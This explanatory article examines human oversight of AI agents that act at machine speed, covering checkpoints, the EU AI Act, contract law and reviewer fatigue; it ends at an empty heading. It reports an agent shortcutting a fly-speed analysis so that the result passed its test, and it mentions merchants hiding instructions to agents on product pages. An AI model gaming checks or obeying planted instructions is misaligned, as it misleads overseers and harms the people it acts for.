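# Human oversight of AI agents that act at machine speed

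## What is the proposed division of oversight?

Human oversight of AI agents is how people monitor, check, interrupt or overrule software that acts on their behalf. The subject became pressing in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, records a sharp increase in the deployment of agents that year and a parallel rise in their autonomy. Unlike earlier AI products, which answered a question and stopped, an agent carries a task through many steps, and it may pay a supplier, delete a file or strike a deal with another company's agent faster than a person can read about it.

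Under one proposal, people supervise actions that could do serious harm, while agents bargain and form short-lived groups among themselves without anyone watching.

### Agents and their principals

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it runs this loop. The language model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions such as a web search or a payment, then returns the result to the model as new text. Further software, called the scaffold, supplies particular tools, a memory or access to outside services. A designer can also use the harness to make the agent pause for a person's consent.

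Reid and colleagues use words like "plans" and "negotiates" as shorthand for outputs that would count as planning or negotiating if a person had produced them. They make no claim about understanding or intent.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a small example of the loop. Anthropic, an AI company, gave its model Claude an office vending machine to run at a profit. The agent worked out that employees wanted specialty drinks, found suitable products and adjusted the stock. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and by the end of the month the machine had lost money. Anthropic repeated the trial months later with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. Results in its own offices improved a good deal, but the same system at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave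 away a PlayStation 5. The sums were trivial, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the failure was spread across the whole period of operation rather than contained in any single output.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a system designed to work without step-by-step instructions. This is one reason the debate concerns oversight while an agent runs, and not only testing beforehand. Reading the finished output does not reliably catch errors either.

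Definitions of an agent differ on whether it must act without a person approving each action, which matters for oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) counts as an agent any system that uses AI to select and take actions towards a goal without such approval. This includes drones and self-driving vehicles, but it also makes the absence of approval part of the definition. Defining an agent by the loop leaves open how often a person has to approve its actions, which is the matter in dispute.

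Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. For the vending machine, the principal was Anthropic. Two agents that deal with each other may have the same principal. If they have different ones, neither principal can normally inspect the other's agent or switch it off.

Some of an agent's steps matter more to its principal than others. A commitment is a step, such as paying, signing or deleting, that binds the principal or changes something outside the conversation. Ordering from a supplier is a commitment, but requesting its price list is not.

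### Machine speed

An action happens at machine speed if it is over before a person could read it, judge it and step in. This depends on how much there is to read and how hard it is to judge, as well as on how fast the computer is.

The timeline below compares the two. Its figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The agent makes one tool call (a single use of software, such as a database query or an order form) per second, and each call comes with a 60-word description. The person reads four words a second, takes ten seconds to judge what the description means, and takes one second to press a stop button.

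| Seconds elapsed | The agent | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | starts its first tool call | starts to read about the first call |
| 1 | has finished 1 call | has read four words |
| 15 | has finished 15 calls | reaches the end of the description |
| 25 | has finished 25 calls | concludes that the first call was a mistake |
| 26 | has finished 26 calls | presses stop |

On these assumptions, anything an agent can finish in under 26 seconds happens at machine speed. Even an agent ten times slower, making one call every ten seconds, would finish two calls before the person pressed stop. The person would also fall behind on reading, since one minute of the faster agent's work produces 3,600 words, which take 15 minutes to read.

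Ten seconds may well be too little time for the judgement. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) observes that people need time to work out what has gone wrong and regain control, sometimes much more than the system's designers expected. Some people also take far longer than average, especially under stress. He asks whether an air traffic controller called back to the screen by an alarm would have time to drop another task, understand the situation, decide and contact the aircraft.

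Speed matters most when an agent commits its principal to another organisation, because undoing the commitment is slow. As Reid and colleagues point out, the principal cannot reverse it alone, and any remedy moves only as fast as people and courts do. When several agents act in a chain, a failure can also pass from one to the next before anyone intervenes.

### Three forms of oversight

An approval checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person agrees. The common name for this is "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help train the model.

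A checkpoint can send only some actions to a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one with three stages. Deny rules first block dangerous actions, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers five settings along these lines, from a prompt before every dangerous action to no checkpoints at all. A designer needs enough prompts to prevent irreversible damage, but few enough that people don't start clicking "approve" by reflex.

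Under continuous supervision ("human on the loop"), a person watches the agent act and can stop it at any moment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) breaks the work into monitoring, deciding and intervening. The overseer gathers information, weighs the risks against the goals of the oversight, and then overrides an output, halts the system or does nothing. Each intervention changes what the overseer must monitor next. The overseer can also be the user, as when a radiologist overrides a wrong reading from a diagnostic system. Because the agent keeps acting unless someone stops it, continuous supervision depends on a person noticing problems in time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the person needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one.

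In review after the fact, a person examines what the agent has already done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* discusses a broad version called "over the loop", in which people set the objectives and review aggregate performance. This works for large volumes, but people discover individual harm late, and the reviewer needs a record of the agent's actions, not only its predictions. One of the patterns in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) is a borderline case, in which the agent does the work and a person inspects the result before the agent commits it. A lawyer who reads an agent's draft contract before anyone signs it is reviewing finished work, but she is also an approval checkpoint for the commitment.

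The three forms go back to the levels of automation in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In Sheridan's later restatement, the computer at level 5 acts only if a person approves, at level 6 it gives a person limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person.

### The proposal and its rivals

The proposal has two halves:

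1. People supervise high-stakes actions, those whose harm would be large, hard to reverse, or borne by people who did not agree to it.
2. Agents negotiate with one another and form temporary coalitions unsupervised. A temporary coalition is a group of agents, often with different principals, that agree to act together for one task and then disband.

"Supervise" in the first half of the proposal could mean any of the three forms. If the aim is prevention, supervising an action at machine speed has to mean a checkpoint, because by definition nobody can step in once the action has begun. "Unsupervised" in the second half means that no person approves or watches the exchange as it happens. The proposal doesn't rule out reading the record later.

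The first half is close to current advice and practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends different forms of oversight for different stakes, with individual approval for decisions above a set value or about vulnerable people. *Externalization in LLM Agents* lists a similar arrangement among the common designs, in which the agent runs on its own under normal conditions and stops for a person when it encounters sensitive data, an irreversible operation or a low confidence score.

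The second half concerns deliberate coordination between agents, which Reid and colleagues found was rare when they consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for their August 2026 framework. Most agents were internal assistants for tasks such as programming, research or scheduling, and they interacted, if at all, through shared documents, calendars and code. Programming agents were an exception, since some of them start other agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Customer-facing agents had narrow roles and strict limits. Reid and colleagues nevertheless expect agents from different organisations to deal with each other more often as suppliers and customers deploy their own.

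The argument for the division is that human attention is limited and should go to the few steps where a mistake would be serious. A negotiation may run to hundreds of non-binding messages, and requiring a person to approve each one would cancel out most of the benefit of using agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that approving every action of an agent on a long task is impossible by construction. The argument holds only if someone can identify the high-stakes actions beforehand and little harm occurs before an agent reaches one.

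There are three rival answers:

- A person approves everything of consequence, so that the agent pauses before each such action, whatever its size.
- Software supervises software, as in the scheme of Blycha and colleagues, where programs check each act against legal rules while the agent runs, or in the growing use of AI to oversee AI that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports among leading developers.
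- The agents slow down, for example through a cap on their rate of action or a window for cancelling a deal before it becomes binding, both of which Reid and colleagues include among the available controls.

### An invented example: four hospitals and 1,000 pumps

In this invented example, four hospitals each need 250 pumps, and each has a purchasing agent to buy them. The hospitals are separate organisations, so each agent has a different principal. All four agents plan to buy from the same supplier, whose list price is $1,000 a pump. The supplier takes 10% off orders of 500 or more and 20% off orders of 1,000.

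| Hospitals in the order | Pumps | Price per pump | Total | Cost to each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | $1,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | 500 | $900 | $450,000 | $225,000 |
| 3 | 750 | $900 | $675,000 | $225,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | $800 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

Adding a third hospital gets the first two no further discount, but a fourth brings the order to 1,000 pumps and lowers the price for everyone. The four hospitals' agents find each other and agree on a joint order of $800,000. Each hospital pays $200,000, which is $50,000 less than it would pay alone. The agents disband 40 seconds after first contact. At the rates assumed in the timeline above, four agents would generate 9,600 words of description in that time, and one person would need 40 minutes to read them.

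Each hospital has a checkpoint that requires a person's approval only for purchases above $300,000, and each agent applies this rule to its own hospital's share of the joint order. Each share is $200,000, which is below the limit, as the $250,000 for a separate order would have been. No agent therefore stops for approval, and nobody at the four hospitals sees the joint order before the agents have agreed to it.

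## What does the law require now?

The main statute on human oversight of AI, the EU's AI Act, would not require anyone at the four hospitals to look at their joint order. Its oversight rules do not apply yet, and when they do, they will cover only listed sensitive uses, which do not include buying pumps. Contract law already applies, and in many places it would bind the hospitals to what their agents agreed to.

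### Article 14: what a person must be able to do

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and attaches most of its duties to the high-risk ones. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which do not include ordinary financial loss.

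The third paragraph requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. On a natural reading, a more autonomous system needs stronger oversight, although people usually give an agent more autonomy so they can spend less time overseeing it.

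The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below interprets each point for an AI agent and is not part of the Act.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance | needs some form of alert, since nobody can read everything the agent does |
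| (b) | remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it | matters most where one person approves many requests in a row |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | the person has to see what a proposed action would do |
| (d) | decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | easy with a draft, hard with a payment that another organisation has received |
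| (e) | intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state | in the timeline above, the person presses stop after 26 calls |

None of the five points specifies when a person must act. A provider could try to satisfy them with an approval checkpoint before each payment, continuous supervision, or a mix of the two. When the agent acts at machine speed, only the checkpoint could prevent a bad payment.

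The fifth paragraph is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

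### Article 26: what the deployer must do

Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose;
- monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities;
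- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

Gardhouse and colleagues think these duties require little. In their reading of the Act, the provider has to design and describe oversight measures, while the deployer only has to appoint competent people, observe the system and suspend it when a risk appears. They doubt that the general duty to follow instructions covers setting up a complex oversight mechanism. This may be too pessimistic, because Article 26 also mentions the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources to implement the measures the provider has indicated, which presupposes that the deployer implements them. A hospital that disabled a checkpoint described in the instructions could hardly claim to be following them. But this argument works only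 if the provider included the checkpoint in the instructions.

### When the duties start, and for whom

The Act has no category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers, takes the view that two general definitions cover them. An agent is normally an "AI system", and it normally contains a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. The rules for both therefore apply to agents. Articles 14 and 26, however, bind only high-risk systems, and there are two ways for a system to become one:

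- It is intended for a use in one of the eight areas in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring or law enforcement. The duties for these systems start on 2 December 2027.
- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I (medical devices and lifts, for example), and that legislation requires an outside body to assess it. The duties for these systems start on 2 August 2028.

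The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the standard on human oversight was still in preparation.

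If a high-risk system is on the market before the rules for it take effect, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the language model inside an agent may well count as such a change, but the Act does not settle this.

A few rules already apply to agents that are not high-risk. The Act bans harmful manipulation, and since 2 August 2026 it has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Neither rule requires anyone to supervise the agent.

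### Why a purchasing agent usually falls outside

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) goes through the common types of business agent and identifies which rules each would trigger. Four of these types show the difference between high-risk uses and others.

| Type of agent | Typical actions | High-risk under the Act? |
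|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | screens and ranks applicants, schedules interviews | yes |
| Finance | checks invoices, sends them for approval, triggers payments | only if it judges creditworthiness |
| Customer service | answers questions, processes refunds | only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Sales | qualifies leads, drafts offers, runs advertising | no high-risk trigger identified |

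A hospital's purchasing agent is closest to the finance agent. It spends money, but buying supplies is not an Annex III use. The pumps it orders may be medical devices under Annex I, but the agent plays no part in how they work, so it is not a safety component.

The Act classifies a whole system as "high-risk" by its purpose, while the proposal classifies individual actions as "high-stakes" by the harm they could do. Article 14 therefore covers even the trivial steps of an agent that ranks five applicants for a temporary job, but it doesn't cover an agent that commits four hospitals to $800,000.

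The broadest exception concerns agents sold as able to do almost anything. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is taken to intend those uses, so the system counts as high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the marketing suggests those uses are included. A general office agent could therefore come under Article 14 even if a hospital used it only to buy pumps.

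The deployer can also make an agent subject to the rules by changing its purpose. If a hospital set its purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the design duties in Article 14. The original provider would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for a high-risk use.

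Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would also assess several connected systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. This includes agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The aim is to stop providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts. The pump-buying coalition would still fall outside the high-risk rules, because purchasing is not a high-risk use, whether agents do it jointly or alone. Four agents that pooled staff records to decide which nurses to dismiss would probably be covered, even if each did only a small part of the work.

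Arthur Cox also reports that human involvement does not affect a system's classification, so a provider cannot take a recruitment agent out of the high-risk category by adding an approval checkpoint. Article 14 still applies to the agent, and the checkpoint is one way to comply with it.

The draft could still change. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and closed its consultation in July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was planned for the end of 2026, and Legal 500 noted that the Commission had not adopted it by 20 November. Even the final version will be guidance, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft covers only classification. The Commission has promised further guidelines on what high-risk systems must do, so providers do not yet have its official view of how Article 14 applies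 to an agent.

### Do the rules suit agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a kind of control over high-risk agents that is difficult to establish. Such control requires a person who can follow the system's behaviour in real time and a technical means of halting or reversing what it does. They doubt that either condition can be met, particularly where several agents interact faster than people can follow.

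Two standard safety tools, kill switches and rollbacks, may not work for AI agents. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so somebody has to anticipate and define those events, which is often impossible for an agent working in unfamiliar situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no safe state to return to if the agent has already done something irreversible.

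Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act does not make suppliers of language models disclose enough to the companies that build agents. These companies often buy the model from another company, and they need detailed knowledge of its behaviour to help overseers interpret outputs and detect failures. A voluntary code of practice for the most capable models lists loss of control as a risk to assess and collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk. It contains little on how to oversee an agent and nothing specific on emergency stops.

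Others argue that the Act needs no special rules for agents. The European Commission calls its general definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". Nannini and colleagues describe the lack of a separate category for agents as deliberate, because a law based on what systems do does not need rewriting each time the technology changes. They add that an agent meets every element of the definition of an AI system, including "varying levels of autonomy" and the ability to influence its environment.

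This convincingly explains which systems the Act covers, but Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems. They object that a provider may be unable to do what Article 14 requires, and a broad definition doesn't answer that objection. Nannini and colleagues themselves conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 an advisory body to the Commission was still discussing agents as a possible topic for future work.

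The proportionality test offers a partial solution. If an agent stops for approval before each commitment, it halts before anything irreversible has happened, which is about as safe a state as an agent can be in. A provider could argue that such checkpoints meet points (d) and (e) better than a stop button would. The agent's non-binding messages would then go without real-time supervision, much as the proposal intends. It is unknown whether regulators would accept this argument, and point (a) would still require someone to be able to detect anomalies in those messages.

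### Contract law already lets machines bind people

Long before language models, companies used software to place and accept orders, and legislators made sure that the resulting contracts were valid. In the US, the central text is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which a body of state-appointed lawyers drafted in 1999 as a template for the states. Every state except New York has enacted it. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that can initiate an action or respond without review by an individual, which is broad enough to include an AI agent. A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, likewise bars courts from refusing to recognise a contract solely because electronic agents formed it, provided that the agents' actions are legally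 attributable to the person to be bound.

So a hospital could not escape the pump order simply by showing that nobody had read it. It might have other defences, such as mistake or lack of authority, which section 14 leaves to ordinary contract law. But the $300,000 checkpoint is an internal rule that the supplier may never have heard of. Under the 1999 Act, a person who makes a mistake when dealing with an electronic agent can cancel the mistake's effect if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it, and if the person reports it promptly and has not benefited from it. This protects an individual who mistypes an order, but not an organisation whose own agent has made a bad deal.

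China has a similar rule. Under Article 48 of its E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, a contract made through an automated system has legal effect for the party using the system.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) extends the approach internationally. It is a template from the United Nations commission on international trade law and binds nobody until a country enacts it. It confirms that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the automated system's actions. It attributes those actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

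It also covers unexpected actions by an agent. Suppose that a hospital's agent orders 25,000 pumps instead of 250. The supplier could not rely on the order if the hospital could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, this. The rule would cover absurd orders, but a bad bargain, such as a price 15% too high, would probably stand because the other side might have no reason to think it was unexpected.

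In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its website chatbot gave a customer inaccurate advice. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and the chatbot's answer was that he could claim the reduction after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected the argument. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The decision bound the two parties but does not bind other courts, and the chatbot had not concluded a contract for anyone, so the case is weaker support than often claimed for the idea that companies must honour their AI's statements.

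American courts have begun to deal with AI agents. In 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the court treated the user who directs the agent as the person who accesses Amazon's systems under the US computer-misuse statute. This fits the pattern in contract law, where the software's actions are attributed to whoever uses it.

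The law makes an agent's commitment binding without requiring anyone to approve it. A hospital that wants a person to see an order before it takes effect has to arrange that itself.

### Binding rules elsewhere, guidance and a proposal

Outside the AI Act, the general laws that come closest to requiring human oversight protect individuals from automated decisions about them. All three of these are binding and in force:

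- Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits them by contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene.
- UK data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, lets people obtain human intervention in significant automated decisions and contest the result.
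- Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

These laws would matter if an agent rejected a patient's application for a payment plan. They would not help a hospital that had bought too many pumps, because the hospital is not an individual and the order is not a decision about anyone's personal data. Neither the UK nor the US federal government has a general AI statute, and US state and local rules on AI in hiring deal mainly with discrimination and notice. Securities trading and electronic payments have their own binding rules.

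In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a voluntary framework written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can reach and do, to keep people accountable for it, to test and monitor it, and to give users the information they need. It recommends human approval at significant points, such as before a high-stakes or irreversible action, and warns that reviewers may come to trust the agent too readily. This advice is close to the first half of the proposed division of oversight, and considerably closer than the AI Act's list of uses.

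The EU may soon go further for consumers. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. If the Parliament and the Council agree on it, it would apply 12 months after entering into force. According to William Fry, a company that offers consumers a contracting agent would have to let each consumer choose between three settings on first use: confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria such as a price limit, or confirm none. The consumer could change the setting at any time. Regardless of the setting, the agent would have to stop for confirmation if its provider received payment for proposing the contract or had another conflict of interest.

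The middle setting would give consumers a legal right to a checkpoint like the ones the hospitals built for themselves, and the conflict-of-interest rule would add a reason to require approval, whatever the size of the purchase. But the proposal would not cover contracts between businesses, and its confirmation rules exclude financial services. It leaves national law to decide whether a contract is valid and who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. Its ban on manipulative design protects consumers who look at an interface, but William Fry finds nothing in it that directly addresses a merchant who hides instructions to the agent on a product page.

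## Can people keep watch continuously, and can software help?

The number of people a hospital needs to check its agents' orders depends on how many requests the agents send and how long each one takes to judge. Busy agents can need more reviewers than an organisation would hire. Even with enough reviewers, the checking may be poor, because people miss rare problems when almost everything they see is harmless. In a 2026 test, 1,053 participants stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Software stopped most of the same commands, but a software monitor raises false alarms and can make the same mistakes as the agent it watches.

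### How many reviewers does it take?

A simple formula gives the minimum:

Reviewers needed = requests per hour × hours per review ÷ share of working time usable for reviews

Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, each agent makes 20 tool calls an hour, and a tenth of those calls go to a person for review. That makes 100 requests an hour. If each review takes two minutes, the requests would fully occupy 3.3 reviewers. If reviewers can spend only 70% of their time on reviews, the organisation needs 4.8 of them, or five in practice.

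The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Case | Requests per hour | Reviewers at full use | Reviewers at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, a tenth of calls reviewed, two minutes each | 100 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| The same, but five minutes each | 100 | 8.3 | 11.9 |
| The same, but every call reviewed for two minutes | 1,000 | 33.3 | 47.6 |
| One agent making a call every second, a tenth reviewed for two minutes | 360 | 12.0 | 17.1 |

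Reviewing every call would take nearly one person per agent. The agent in the last row, which works at the speed assumed in the earlier timeline, would need 17 people by itself.

Reviewers cannot spend all their time reviewing, partly because they need breaks and partly because requests arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from request to decision is the average review time divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. If reviews average two minutes, a reviewer who is busy 70% of the time takes about seven minutes on average to answer a request. One who is busy 95% of the time takes 40 minutes, and at 100% the queue keeps growing.

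*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for institutions that review AI output, turns this limit into a rule. The institution caps the combined time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and everything else waits in a queue. The cap has to apply to the time reviewers actually spend, because if the institution admitted work by its estimated length and required reviewers to finish all of it, they would be overloaded whenever the estimates were too low.

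Agents do no work while they wait for approval, so an organisation with a long queue has a reason to hurry its reviewers. If the organisation in the first row employed one reviewer instead of five, that person would have 42 usable minutes for 100 requests, or 25 seconds each. That is enough time to read about 100 words but not to think about them, yet the records would still show that a person had approved every request. This is oversight saturation, in which agents produce more decisions than their reviewers can examine and review becomes a formality.

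The formula also assumes that a reviewer's hundredth decision is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose accuracy declines after too many reviews. A program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to the reviewer, who makes no mistakes up to a set capacity, say 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%. By the 45th review, it is 60%.

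Turan ran the model on 125 actions by a programming agent, most of them chosen to be hard to classify. When the reviewer's capacity was 25, sending 64% of the actions to the reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action let 57% through, because the reviewer was worn out by the time many of the dangerous actions arrived. The best share to send rose with the reviewer's capacity but stayed below 100%. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only that more review can be less safe if reviewers tire this quickly.

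### What people miss when little happens

Wartime radar operators were missing signals on long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth studied this problem by having people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. In Mackworth's related experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their performance.

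The clock test is more monotonous than an agent's log, but in some ways easier. Mackworth's participants knew exactly what to look for and could recognise it at a glance, and it came every two or three minutes. A person watching an agent may wait days for a harmful action and then have to work out that it is harmful.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an argument about industrial plants rather than an experiment, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires practised skill, but the operator no longer gets the practice. Watching requires sustained attention, which Mackworth had found people cannot give. Bainbridge added that if a computer decides faster than a person, or weighs more factors, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can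 only judge whether the results look acceptable. Someone supervising an AI agent that acts at machine speed is in much the same position.

Even attentive reviewers are prone to automation bias. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, many of them about software that advises doctors. In the comparable studies it pooled, people who received wrong advice from the software were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people without it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) concluded from the research that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions do not prevent it. If so, the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias will achieve little by itself.

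Ben Green (2022) applied these findings to legislation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an official's nominal oversight makes it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. He proposed that before adopting a system, an agency should have to produce evidence that people can oversee it. Green studied policies and earlier experiments, not officials at work, and the algorithms mostly produced a single prediction, such as a risk score, whereas an agent gives its overseer considerably more to check.

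### What happens when people oversee agents

Research on the oversight of AI agents is recent and mostly small in scale. Some of the most detailed observations come from *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society. They observed a computational biology laboratory whose staff were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out routine research tasks. The staff set repeatable tasks and examined the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously.

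In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group. Instead, it used one fly's data for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result was within the permitted margin and passed the test. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

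Another kind of error was harder to see. To label when a fly's leg was on the ground, an agent had to combine data from two programming languages, one of which numbers video frames from zero and the other from one. If the agent overlooked the difference, every label was off by one frame, but the program still ran without errors and the graph looked plausible.

A complete log would not have solved the problem for a person watching live. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a person reading four words a second would need 30 minutes to read the 7,230-word log. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing the overseer a few signals that matter for the task instead of everything the agent does. In the laboratory, one such signal was a graph of the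 positions of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the lines on the graph did not alternate, the lead researcher knew at once that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

Experienced programmers also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used programming agents at least weekly. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, worked out plans with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although a test only detects the errors its author thought of. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed.

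*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined missed errors in an experiment where 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code, some of it with defects that produced no visible failure. Participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied considerably. This failure differs from Mackworth's because the participants were alert and busy but could not tell when their checks were inadequate. An organisation could not have identified the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were or by counting the checks they ran.

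Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents damages the skills that oversight requires. A person who delegates work to an agent practises less and understands the work less well, and so gets worse at noticing errors. Some indirect evidence supports this, including programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, research on earlier kinds of automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. None of it tracks people who oversee agents over months to see whether their judgement declines. Samir Passi is an author of Mitchell's paper, the laboratory study and the interview study with developers, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

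Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that agents demand more of the user, because a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan. This makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out, and data from people who use agents every day suggests that they do change how they oversee their agents.

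### How often users approve, interrupt or look away

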